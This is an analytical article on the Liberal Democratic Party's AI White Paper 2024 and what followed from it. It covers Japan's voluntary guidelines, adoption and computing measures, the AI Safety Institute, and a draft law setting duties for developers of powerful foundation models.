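# The Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper 2024: Japan's plan for AI adoption and rules for frontier models

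## What the 2024 white paper was and what it argued

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, in English *AI White Paper 2024: New Strategies in Stage II*, is a 27-page policy document on artificial intelligence. A project team of Japan's main governing party published it on 11 April 2024 under the subtitle "to the most AI-friendly country in the world". The team wanted companies and ministries to adopt AI faster, developers to have more computing power, and the country's new AI Safety Institute to have more staff and money. It also wanted a law, as narrow as possible, for the AI models that carry the greatest risks. The proposed law was the main departure from existing policy, because Japan had until then governed AI mainly through voluntary guidelines.

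### The party and its AI Project Team

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has governed Japan, alone or in coalition, for most of the time since 1955. Groups of its members of parliament do much of its policy work. Each group specialises in a subject, questions officials and outside experts, and writes recommendations for the government, which the party leads. On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the party set up a group for AI called the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, or AI Project Team. It was part of the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which the former digital minister Takuya Hirai headed. Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired the project team and became digital minister in the autumn of 2024, as the trade outlet BlockTempo (2024) reported.

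In the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), the team's first white paper, the politicians credited four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant with much of the work of sorting the issues and writing the text.

Papers by such a team do not bind the government. A paper becomes party policy once the LDP's Policy Research Council approves it. The team then takes it to the prime minister, and ministries decide what to carry over into a plan, a budget or a bill. The 2023 white paper went through this process quickly. According to a party report reproduced in translation in nishio (2023), *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*, Taira and Hirai's colleagues delivered it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, and Taira announced online that the council's approval had made it LDP policy.

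There is less evidence that the party adopted the 2024 paper. On 21 May 2024 the party issued *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), a wider digital strategy, in the name of its Policy Research Council, and included a summary of the AI white paper among the recommendations. This suggests that the party adopted the paper within six weeks, though the date of any separate approval is unclear. Some outside accounts omit the party's process. For example, The Diplomat's *Can Japan Become the 'World's Most AI-friendly Country'?* (2024) attributed the white paper to the government.

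### From the first white paper to the second

The 2023 paper expressed alarm at Japan's position in AI. Authors from Japan accounted for 1.5 per cent of the papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, compared with 45 per cent for China and 21 per cent for the United States. About 21 per cent of Japanese companies had adopted AI, less than half the American share. The team called for a new national strategy under a single command post, more data and computing power for developers, and immediate trials inside government offices.

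The AI White Paper 2024 questioned Japan's reliance on soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that businesses can ignore without legal penalty. Japan had taken this approach to AI since 2019. Hard law, meaning statutory duties backed by orders or penalties, applied to AI only through existing rules for particular sectors, such as medicine and transport. Taira's team thought that the premises of this arrangement had been upset by foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. The leading ones came from Western companies and crossed borders easily. The team reasoned that if Japan kept a framework wholly unlike those of Europe and America, the risks would eventually exceed the benefits, and the Japanese AI market might become isolated. The case for regulation was therefore as much about commerce as about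 safety. The team asked the government to study countermeasures, including legislation, against grave human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes.

The government moved quickly in 2023, starting abroad. At the G7 summit in May, Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree on common rules for advanced AI, including the generative systems that produce text and images. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, G7 ministers had agreed by December on a framework containing international principles and a code of conduct, and the leaders endorsed it. Participating countries can enforce the code by law or leave it to self-regulation. Support soon spread well beyond the G7. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) reports that the "Friends Group" Kishida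 announced in May 2024 had 49 member countries and regions.

In June 2023, a Japanese government council told two ministries to merge their existing AI guidelines and update them for generative AI. This led to the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, according to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The guidelines are voluntary for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI, and are in line with the Hiroshima code.

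Before those guidelines were ready, the Liberal Democratic Party's digital headquarters had already asked the government to prepare legislation that would secure compliance with them. It made the request in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an urgent recommendation on AI safety dated 14 December. The headquarters observed that other countries were looking beyond rule-making to the practical work of testing and securing AI, and it called for an AI safety institute that would draw on several ministries and work with its British and American counterparts. According to Ichikawa (2025), Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was founded within the state's Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, but the legislation took much longer.

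### Whom the team heard

Between April 2023 and March 2024 the team held 33 sessions and, by its own count, exchanged views with more than 80 experts. The annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 paper lists the sessions by date. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was the guest at the first, on 10 April 2023. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke on 4 December. On 7 March 2024 Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo took part in a session on government policy for advanced AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned about the dangers of such systems.

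Most of the other names belong to suppliers, large users of AI and officials. The LDP heard from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as well as NTT, SoftBank and several banks and insurers. The cities of Yokosuka and Osaka described their use of AI. The list also includes academic researchers, but no trade union, consumer body or artists' association, which is a noticeable gap in a paper that touches on job losses and copyright.

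Binding rules came up repeatedly in the last weeks of the series. On 16 February 2024, volunteers from the team's working group of outside specialists presented a draft law, the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)". Five days later, the AI Governance Association presented on governance, and its speakers included the lawyer Hiroki Habuka.

The white paper's proposal for a narrow AI law was not unusual at the time. Habuka (2025), in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, recalled that new regulation had looked likely in all the major developed economies. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, leaving only the member states' approval outstanding. The Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. In the United States, the large developers made voluntary safety commitments in July and September 2023, and President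 Biden issued an executive order in October. According to a summary by Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT (2024), the order placed some controls on foundation models that could gravely endanger national security while promoting research. China issued interim rules for generative AI services in August 2023. Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November, at which both London and Washington announced safety institutes, and the LDP team saw the beginnings of a contest for leadership in the field.

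### "Stage II" and the AI-friendly country

Taira's team began its case in the Liberal Democratic Party's AI White Paper 2024 by writing that nobody could have predicted the state of AI in April 2024 a year earlier. American technology companies were deploying ever more capable general-purpose models, while Japan and others looked for openings in small, efficient models or in combinations of several models. Open-source releases had let almost anyone develop AI. Systems that had handled only text now handled images, video and sound. The team expected just as much change in the following year. It called this period "Stage II", in which more people build and use AI, and technology, services and regulation all change in ways no one can foresee.

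The term has no technical threshold, but it matters for planning, because a fixed plan becomes a liability when nobody can forecast. The team therefore advised companies and public bodies to prepare several scenarios and to rethink their whole approach if circumstances demanded it.

The goal for this period was for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", which the team defined as the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to research, develop and deploy. An AI-friendly country would still regulate AI, and in the next recommendation the team asked government and business to minimise AI's risks to the public while maximising its benefits.

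The Liberal Democratic Party's English summary, *AI White Paper 2024 New Strategies in Stage II* (2024), translates this aim as "maximizing profits". The Japanese word, *rieki*, can mean a company's profit, but here it contrasts with risks to the public and plainly means benefit. The Diplomat repeated the mistranslation.

The slogan also appears in the heading of the first chapter of the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet adopted that December, and the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) kept it in the July 2026 version. The later wording is closer to the original in English than in Japanese. In a Japanese outline of the 2026 plan, the Cabinet Secretariat of Japan uses a phrase that means the country where AI is easiest to develop and use, which omits the loanword "friendly" and the idea of understanding AI.

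### Why safety was supposed to help competitiveness

The team called safety and competitiveness complementary and wanted the government to pursue them together. It reasoned that some organisations were not yet using AI because they did not know what it could do for them, had nobody to introduce it, or found the available services inadequate. Others worried about the risks or about breaking the law. The team argued that clear rules and safer products would remove these worries, so more organisations would adopt AI. Wider use would produce data and attract investment, both of which would lead to better AI, including better safety technology.

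Japan's Cabinet Office made a similar case in its May 2024 paper on AI regulation, comparing rules to guardrails and denying that they conflict with innovation.

The argument is persuasive for rules that resolve uncertainty. If a hospital does not know whether it may use a diagnostic tool, a clear answer helps both the hospital and the company selling the tool. The argument is weaker for duties such as outside testing or regular reporting, where the developer bears the cost and much of the benefit goes to users and the public. The team did not estimate the costs or benefits, or say how much of a burden rules could place on developers and still help competitiveness.

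### Guidelines first, and a law for extreme risks

The preference for soft law follows from the premise of Stage II. The Liberal Democratic Party team feared that rigid legislation would always lag behind a technology changing so fast and in so many directions, whereas ministries can revise a guideline as often as they need to. The team therefore argued that Japan's basic approach should be to have businesses assess and reduce their own risks under the AI Guidelines for Business. Japan would introduce hard law only where the size of the risk or developments abroad made it necessary, and then only to the minimum extent. The team called this a flexible, multi-layered approach.

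The AI White Paper 2024 mostly discussed risks already visible that year: false or biased output, users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, cyberattacks, fraud with faked voices and images, and failures in finance or medicine that spread through a whole system. One sentence went further, reporting that experts around the world were already warning that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be achieved in the future, that humans might lose control of AI, and that a catastrophe might follow. The paper neither endorsed nor disputed this warning. It then said that worry about risk must not make people hesitate to use and develop AI, and did not return to loss of control. The warning is still notable in a governing party's programme for wider AI adoption, but it would be a stretch to treat it as the main reason for the proposed law, which the paper justified by citing public safety,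 national security and the danger of leaving AI a black box once it plays an important role in society.

The team supports that law more firmly in some parts of the white paper than in others. In the opening chapter, it writes that Japan needs to consider a minimal legal response to extremely risky AI. In the chapter on safety, it calls minimal legal duties on safety and transparency necessary for the development of AI that could endanger the public. Its formal recommendation is firmer still, stating that the government should establish the minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks, drawing on the ideas in the volunteers' draft law. A further recommendation leaves the government to work out which models the framework would cover and what their developers would have to do.

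The target of the proposed regulation also changed over the year. In April 2023 the team was thinking about kinds of harm, such as human rights violations or election interference, regardless of which system caused them. In December the party wanted legislation to make businesses follow the guidelines, which address everyone from developers to users. By April 2024 it was proposing duties for the developers of a small number of very powerful models. This much narrower proposal fit better with a promise to make Japan the easiest place in the world to build AI.

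## Adoption, computing power and the AI Safety Institute: what was asked and what was done

Most of the AI Project Team's recommendations were not about a law for powerful models. Much of what the team asked for on adoption, computing power and the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later became government policy, though a good part of it was already under way when the white paper came out.

Three government documents allow a comparison. The Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略 2024 AI パート 抜粋* (2024) is the AI chapter of the government's annual innovation strategy, from mid-2024. The other two are editions of the AI Basic Plan, a national strategy that the AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2025) is the final draft of the first edition, which ministers adopted on 23 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026) is the second edition, which the cabinet approved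 on 14 July 2026.

A match between a recommendation and a later policy does not prove influence. For example, the Liberal Democratic Party team urged the government to publish the AI Guidelines for Business promptly, and two ministries did so on 19 April 2024, eight days after the white paper. But the team had noted that version 1.0 was about to appear after a public consultation, so the guidelines would have come out anyway. The same is true of several other items below.

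| Proposal of April 2024 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI in government, including confidential data | Digital Agency guidebook in June 2024, fuller guideline in May 2025 | Done, building on earlier rules |
| Chief AI officers | Required in ministries from May 2025; no equivalent measure for companies in the Basic Plans | Done in part |
| AI in the small-business IT subsidy | AI in the scheme's name and scope by December 2025 | Done |
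| Innovation box tax break | Law of March 2024, in force from April 2025 | Already under way |
| Clearer regulation | Guidance from 2024; a new council still collecting complaints in October 2026 | Done in part |
| Better data for developers | Renewed promises in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Done in part, with weak results |
| Larger ABCI cloud | ABCI 3.0 in operation from January 2025 | Done, probably already planned |
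| Successor to Fugaku | Commitment in mid-2024; still in development in July 2026 | Under way |
| Finance for data centres | Tax incentives and a regional siting scheme | Done in part |
| Cheap, carbon-free electricity | Studies and demand forecasts | Not done beyond planning |
| Support for AI startups | General support, with no dedicated programme in the Basic Plans | Done in part |
| Disinformation package by summer 2024 | Panel recommendations in September 2024 | Done in part, slightly late |
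| Guidance on copyright | Checklist in July 2024, handbook in November | Done, already under way |
| A stronger AISI | Testing guides and a foreign network; extra staff still only planned in July 2026 | Done in part |

### Officials, companies and regulation

The team feared that Japanese organisations would fall behind on AI as they had on digitalisation and cloud computing. It asked ministries to set an example and to write a guideline that took account of confidential information. Ministries already had a joint agreement on ChatGPT and similar tools, then in its second version. In June 2024 the Digital Agency issued a trial version of a guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI in public administration. AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) describes the guidebook as advice mainly on procurement. In its fuller guideline of May 2025, the agency also told each ministry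 to appoint a chief AI officer.

The team had wanted a wide range of organisations to have such officers, and proposed using the government's ratings of digitally advanced listed firms to encourage companies to do so. Neither edition of the Basic Plan contains a measure of this kind.

Officials' access to AI grew faster than the rules for using it. By July 2026 the government was rolling out Gennai, its own generative AI platform, to 180,000 staff, a scale the Cabinet Office called the largest in Japan. The figure does not show how often staff use the tool. Ministries were still writing rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

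Among the adoption proposals, the clearest match between request and action is the subsidy for small businesses that buy IT. The AI White Paper 2024 asked the government to extend the subsidy to AI, and by December 2025 the scheme had become the Digitalisation and AI Introduction Subsidy, in the form the paper had proposed. However, AI had by then become ordinary business software, so officials may have made the change without the paper's influence.

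The innovation box, which reduces the tax companies pay on income from patents and AI-related software, is a weaker case. Parliament enacted it in March 2024, so the team was endorsing a measure that the governing parties had already agreed.

The request for clearer regulation took the longest to meet. The team wanted firm answers on privacy, copyright, and the laws that restrict who may provide legal or medical services, as well as a way for companies to get their questions answered quickly. Some guidance followed in 2024, including a health ministry guideline on using medical records to develop AI. A bill proposing a larger change had still not become law in July 2026. It would let organisations share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as statistical work, and impose surcharges on those that broke the conditions.

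In October 2026 the government was still asking companies which rules hindered them. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026), a new council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, first met on 22 October and took submissions until the end of the month. Its draft agenda included the legal monopolies of licensed professions, which the team had raised two and a half years earlier, and the status of contracts that AI agents make.

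### Data and computing power

The white paper began its case for public investment with a shortage of chips, which developers around the world were competing to buy. The Liberal Democratic Party team cited a forecast that demand for servers and storage would grow by 15.8 per cent a year in Japan until 2030, against 12.9 per cent worldwide. The team wanted much of the new capacity to be in Japan to protect important data, provide faster service and keep supply reliable in emergencies.

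Two of the White Paper's requests concerned public supercomputers. One was the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology runs as a service for AI developers. The other was Fugaku, Japan's flagship scientific supercomputer, whose successor the team wanted to be good at AI as well as simulation. A fellow of that institute and the director of the centre that runs Fugaku had both briefed the team on 1 March 2024, six weeks before the paper came out. The politicians were probably passing on plans the operators already had and adding their support.

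This is especially likely for ABCI. Its third version opened in January 2025, and nine months is very little time to design, buy and install a large supercomputer. In mid-2024, the Cabinet Office committed the government to start work on a successor to Fugaku with excellent AI performance. Both Basic Plans list the successor as still in development.

The team also asked for financial support to draw private money into data centres. The July 2026 plan offers tax incentives and a scheme for placing data centres in designated regions. It also gives figures for combined public and private investment up to fiscal 2040, including 68 trillion yen for semiconductors and 23.1 trillion yen for AI built for particular industries. These figures are working assumptions and do not commit the state or any company to spend the money. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides from July 2026,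 gives a more modest forecast, in which data centre investment triples from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029.

Electricity has seen the least progress. The team wanted the government to explore every way of securing plentiful, cheap power, preferably carbon-free, and in 2024 the government promised to study the matter. Two years later, it planned to review demand forecasts regularly and coordinate power lines with communications networks. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) again called for electricity and computing power, this time as "national infrastructure".

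Some support for startups also predates the paper, because the economy ministry had briefed the team on aid for model developers in November 2023. The team wanted a dedicated programme for AI startups. The government promised help for innovative companies in all three documents, but did not set out such a programme or a sum of money in any of them.

The team asked for a lasting scheme to supply developers with data from public bodies, more high-quality Japanese text, and examples of how developers could pay private owners of data. Every later plan includes similar promises, but in the Cabinet Office's April 2026 discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて*, officials conceded that past data strategies had not succeeded. One adviser said the debate had gone on for years and nothing had changed.

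The advisers said this was because preparing data is a burden for the staff who hold it and brings them little benefit. Officials now hope employees will first use AI on the untidy data they already have, and then see a reason to organise it.

### Disinformation and copyright

With elections due in many countries in 2024, the team wanted a full set of measures against false information by that summer. It also asked for technology to detect AI-generated images, faster removal of illegal content such as impersonation videos, and a Japanese version of the accord against deceptive AI in elections that 20 global companies had signed in Munich in February. A panel at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its recommendations in September 2024, close to the deadline. The detection technology is taking longer, and the June 2026 draft of the revised Basic Plan still promised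 support for developing it, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Neither Basic Plan mentions an election accord.

On copyright, a government council had just explained how existing law applies to generative AI, and the team praised the decision to leave that law in place. Its request was small, mainly for publicity and more dialogue between AI companies and rights holders. The Agency for Cultural Affairs issued a checklist in July 2024, and the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat published a handbook for rights holders that November. By July 2026 the debate had shifted to the unauthorised use of people's voices, and the government was considering whether that required a change in the law.

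### The AI Safety Institute

AISI was two months old when the white paper appeared. The team wanted the institute to become the centre of Japan's work on testing AI. Its tasks would include developing methods for safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team also asked AISI to recruit experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI, to write training material for chief AI officers, and to study how outside auditors might certify AI systems. The team called for a high-level network with foreign institutes and told the government to provide the necessary budget and staff.

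AISI delivered the methods quickly. In 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red-teaming, both for organisations that develop or provide AI systems. It also joined an international network with members from ten countries and regions, and leads its work on joint testing. These are basic functions of such an institute, so AISI would probably have done the same without the white paper.

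The first Basic Plan called for roughly doubling the workforce of Japan's AISI "immediately". The Cabinet Office's benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had more than 200 staff and an initial budget of £100 million. Seven months later, the Cabinet Office slides still described the doubling as planned. The second Basic Plan promises more technical staff but omits the doubling target. None of these documents gives AISI's current headcount or budget, so it is hard to judge how close a doubled AISI would come to the British institute.

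In its first two years, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) put most of its effort into helping businesses. By early 2026, ministers also wanted it to reassure the public and support national security. Some advisers who discussed AISI at that time doubted that it could do all this with the resources it had, and one suggested pooling staff and money scattered across other bodies. The Cabinet Office said it would consider supervising AISI jointly and finding a stable source of funds.

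The same discussion paper sets out a broader programme for AISI, which would write guidelines and benchmarks for fields such as health care and robotics, build a facility for testing frontier models from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, collect reports of AI incidents, and expand its international work. It would also give technical help in setting up third-party certification. The study of audits that the team requested in 2024 had therefore led to an intention to create a certification scheme, though none was operating yet.

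The AI models of 2026 probably did more than the white paper to renew interest in AISI. Japan Herald reported that the revised plan's warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks was written with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. At a meeting on 10 July 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she would strengthen AISI and review the AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI itself (Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). AISI may take on more work, since the volunteers' draft law made it a possible recipient of developers' reports and the 2026 amendment outline would give it a larger role.

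### Did Japan become AI-friendly?

The team defined an AI-friendly country partly by how easily people could use AI, so adoption is a fair test. Japan started far behind. The Cabinet Office's 2025 summary of the AI bill cited a 2023 survey in which 9 per cent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States. Among businesses, the figures were 47 per cent in Japan and 85 per cent in the United States. The next year's survey showed growth everywhere.

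| Generative AI use (per cent) | Individuals, 2023 | Individuals, 2024 | Businesses, 2023 | Businesses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1 | 26.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| United States | 46.3 | 68.8 | 84.7 | 90.6 |
| Germany | 34.6 | 59.2 | 72.7 | 90.3 |
| China | 56.3 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 95.8 |

In the year of the white paper, individual use in Japan almost tripled, but the gap with the United States widened from 37 to 42 percentage points. The gap in business use narrowed from 38 points to 35.

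Adoption rose much more the following year. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) reported that 58.8 per cent of individuals were using generative AI or had used it before. Business use reached 86.4 per cent, according to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026). The ministry also found that the share of Japanese companies with a policy of using generative AI rose from 49.7 to 68.9 per cent, while the American share stayed a little above 80 per cent.

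These figures somewhat overstate AI use in Japan. The ministry surveyed teenagers for the first time, and among people aged 20 and over the share was 52.2 per cent. It left out people over 69, a large group in Japan. According to the survey notes in the ministry's *国内外における最新の情報通信技術の研究開発及びデジタル活用の動向に関する調査研究* (2026), the business respondents were managers at firms with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise. Still, the rise is too large for changes in the sample to explain, and Koiwai (2026) cites a separate government survey from February 2026 that put individual use at 55 per cent.

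Japan looks less impressive on stricter measures. Microsoft estimated that 22.5 per cent of Japan's population used generative AI in early 2026, which placed it 48th. The United States was 21st with 31.3 per cent. But Japan had the third-fastest growth, and it ranked above China, which leads the Japanese ministry's surveys. Use is also uneven across the economy. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) reported adoption rates of 8.9 per cent in health and care and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, both fields with severe labour shortages.

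The overall rise is hard to credit to the white paper, because AI products improved greatly over these years and use grew in every country surveyed. The survey answers also give reason to doubt the team's theory that clear rules would bring in hesitant users. Among people in Japan who did not use generative AI in 2024, the most common reasons were that they had no need for it (40.4 per cent) and that they did not know how to use it (38.6 per cent). Training and better products could change that, but regulation would do little. The theory may hold better for companies, which face more legal risk.

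The government has no numerical target for judging any of this. In the first Basic Plan it wanted almost everyone, of every generation, to be willing to try AI, and in the second it wanted almost everyone to use AI daily. In both editions it promised suitable benchmarks but named none. Advisers on the revision called performance indicators very important, and in October 2026 the government's expert panel was still setting up a working group to devise them.

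Outside commentary on the adoption agenda was fairly favourable, and sometimes too generous. Writing in The Diplomat in October 2024, three academics judged the second white paper "overwhelmingly growth-oriented" compared with the first. They credited Japan's policies with attracting investors, citing promises of $2.9 billion from Microsoft for data centres and cloud services and 2.26 trillion yen from Amazon, though both companies had announced these sums before the white paper came out. They also wrote that Japanese brands led the world in deploying AI, citing a report that 82 per cent of businesses had AI solutions or pilots, compared with 61 per cent in the United States. The 82 per cent included partial projects and trials, and official surveys ranked Japan last of four countries.

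The main reservation they reported was a worry that Japanese AI companies could face restrictions in Europe and America if Japan's rules were considered too lax there. This was also one of the team's own reasons for wanting some binding law.

In its May 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party declared that the proposals in its three earlier papers had been "reliably translated into real policy". Most of its examples, such as the AI Strategy Council and the Hiroshima AI Process, date from 2023. The party also admitted that Japan remained far behind other major countries in business adoption, investment and skilled people. Japan's ambition has nevertheless grown. In November 2026 Nippon.com carried the headline *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Unlike the earlier goal of being "friendly" to AI, this one invites comparison with the two leading AI powers.

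## The draft law for developers of the most powerful models

Five outside specialists wrote the draft law behind the white paper's call for binding rules. They were Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, and four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada. Ikegai had briefed the politicians on European and American information law about two weeks before the group presented its proposal. The specialists' draft Basic Law was a set of 19 slides with no articles, legal definitions or amounts for fines, and they marked many points as undecided.

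The Liberal Democratic Party team endorsed the idea of such a law without adopting the draft's contents or committing to any particular duty or penalty. It drew on the draft's ideas in calling for a "minimum necessary" framework, but left the government to settle the scope and duties in light of developments abroad and the Hiroshima AI Process. For medicine, finance and self-driving cars, the team asked the government to consider revising the existing sector laws.

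The team printed one of the slides as Appendix 4 of the white paper. That slide outlines the mechanism and lists most of the open questions but leaves out the drafters' main reasons for wanting a law. In 2025, Parliament took a different approach and passed the AI Promotion Act, which the OECD says sets no detailed compliance obligations or penalties.

### The case for binding rules

The drafters' slides for the Liberal Democratic Party team began with rules in other countries. EU negotiators had agreed on fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. China required safety assessments of generative AI services that could sway public opinion. The American evidence was weaker because, as the drafters acknowledged, President Biden's executive order bound only federal agencies. They relied instead on a rule the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024, which would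 require cloud companies, rather than AI developers, to report deals for training powerful models.

The drafters worried that the Japanese government would lack information about some powerful models, which is a stronger reason for a law than keeping up with other countries. They imagined a company in an emerging country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, whose powerful model becomes the basis for services in Japan. The government would have no information about the model's specifications, training data or security, and could hardly assess the risk. The drafters thought this might become a serious threat to economic security.

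They also expected problems with a large American developer that cooperates. Such a company might normally give Japan information voluntarily, in line with the Hiroshima code. But after a serious incident, it would attend first to American and European authorities with legal powers. Japan would receive later and less accurate information than those authorities, and the harm could spread in the meantime.

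This argument is fairly strong because it depends only on a company under pressure answering first to the regulators who can punish it, not on a forecast of how dangerous AI will become. However, the drafters cited no case of this happening, and a legal duty would not guarantee that the Japanese government heard as quickly as the US government did.

American developers' promises add to the case for a law. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which also lists Japan among the governments that Washington consulted. The Biden administration called the July promises only a first step towards binding obligations in the text it published, *Voluntary commitments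 from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and OpenAI, one of the signatories, includes the same clause on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. A Japanese law with similar contents would add little to the burden on companies that kept their promises and would mainly affect those that had made none.

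### How the law would work

The drafters called their scheme co-regulation. According to Atsumi & Sakai's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, this means the government defines what companies must do and the private sector decides how they do it.

Japan already regulated large online platforms in this way, and the drafters used that law as their model. The economy ministry, METI, designates the platforms that most need oversight. According to METI, these platforms must disclose their terms and submit a yearly report with a self-evaluation, which the minister reviews. In its outline of the law, *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms*, METI promises to keep state involvement to "the minimum necessary", the same phrase that the white paper used for AI.

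Under the draft Basic Law, the state would first designate developers of foundation models of "a certain scale and purpose". Only those developers would have duties under the law, and Atsumi & Sakai understood that the drafters did not mean to include small models or startups.

Each designated developer would have to set up arrangements for seven tasks. The drafters took the list from the American commitments and compared the two on a slide. One task concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it.

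| Duty in the draft | American commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test safety internally and externally for AI in particularly high-risk areas | Test all major public releases for dangers including weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | Draft may cover fewer models |
| Share risk information with companies and government | Work towards sharing it, for example through an industry forum | Draft is firmer but less detailed |
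| Invest in cybersecurity for unreleased weights | The same, with safeguards against insiders | Draft does not mention insiders |
| Promote outside detection and reporting of vulnerabilities | Encourage it with bounties, contests or prizes | Draft names no method |
| Tell users that generative AI is in use | Mark AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | Draft is broader but technically looser |
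| Publish capabilities and limits | Publish these with safety evaluations and test results | Draft has less detail |
| Promote research on social risks | Prioritise such research, including on bias and privacy | Very similar |
| None | Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Draft omits it |

The drafters were right that the two lists match in principle. The most important difference is in the testing duty. The American companies promised to test every major new model more powerful than any on the market in July 2023 for a range of dangers. The draft law's phrase "AI in particularly high-risk areas" could refer to dangerous abilities, such as helping to design weapons, or to sensitive fields of use, such as medicine. If it means fields of use, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot might not have to test it at all.

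All seven duties would require a developer to have arrangements in place, such as a testing programme, but the draft set no level of danger at which the developer would have to withhold a model. Atsumi & Sakai noted that the draft, unlike the European rules, did not provide for immediate bans on models or services because of their content.

The law would state the duties in general terms. Individual companies or industry associations would publish standards or codes of conduct specifying details such as how often to run tests and how well to protect the weights. The drafters pointed to the EU, where private standards bodies turn the AI Act's abstract requirements into specific ones. This approach partly addresses a concern raised in the white paper, that legislation would lag behind technology, because an association can revise a code without going to parliament. The drawback is that companies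 would help to define their own obligations. The drafters had not decided whether a standards body should do this work, whether other affected groups should help to write the codes, or whether to add a certification scheme.

Designated developers would report regularly on their compliance to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, consult interested parties if it wished, and publish its findings. In some cases it could demand corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could require further reports and inspect its premises. The final sanctions would be surcharges (administrative fines) and criminal penalties. Private bodies could also suspend or withdraw a developer's certification.

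The slides are inconsistent about what would lead to a penalty. On the enforcement slide, the Liberal Democratic Party volunteers listed breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, but on the summary slide that became Appendix 4, they listed breaches of duties and orders in general. Under the narrower version, a developer that did no safety testing and reported this would face no penalty until it disobeyed an order. That version, which Atsumi & Sakai also described, fits co-regulation better, because it would be harsh to prosecute a company over a duty whose details come from an industry code.

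### A foreign laboratory under the draft

Suppose a foreign laboratory with no office in Japan trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it online. A Japanese software company uses the model in a customer service product for banks.

The government would first have to decide whether a model is large enough for the law to cover. The drafters suggested considering the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the training data, or whether the model is for general use, but they set no threshold. Size is only a rough guide to danger, and the white paper described a trend towards small models with high performance, so a fixed threshold could soon miss dangerous models or cover ordinary ones. The American executive order used computing power. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as a Cabinet Office panel noted in December 2024.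 Developers can easily calculate how many operations they used, but outsiders can only estimate the number.

The drafters also had not decided whether the state should designate developers on its own or require them to notify it first. To designate them on its own, the state would need powers to investigate, and the drafters left open whether to grant them. If the law relied on notification, a developer might stay silent, and the drafters had not settled whether to punish that. Without effective powers to investigate or punish, the law would mostly apply to cooperative companies and miss the secretive developer that the drafters feared.

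The drafters asked whether the law should apply only to models used in services provided in Japan. Under that rule, the law would cover the laboratory because of the banks' customer service product. A rule that required a Japanese office would exempt the laboratory and could leave domestic developers with duties that their foreign rivals escaped. Without any limit, Japan would claim authority over developers with no connection to the country.

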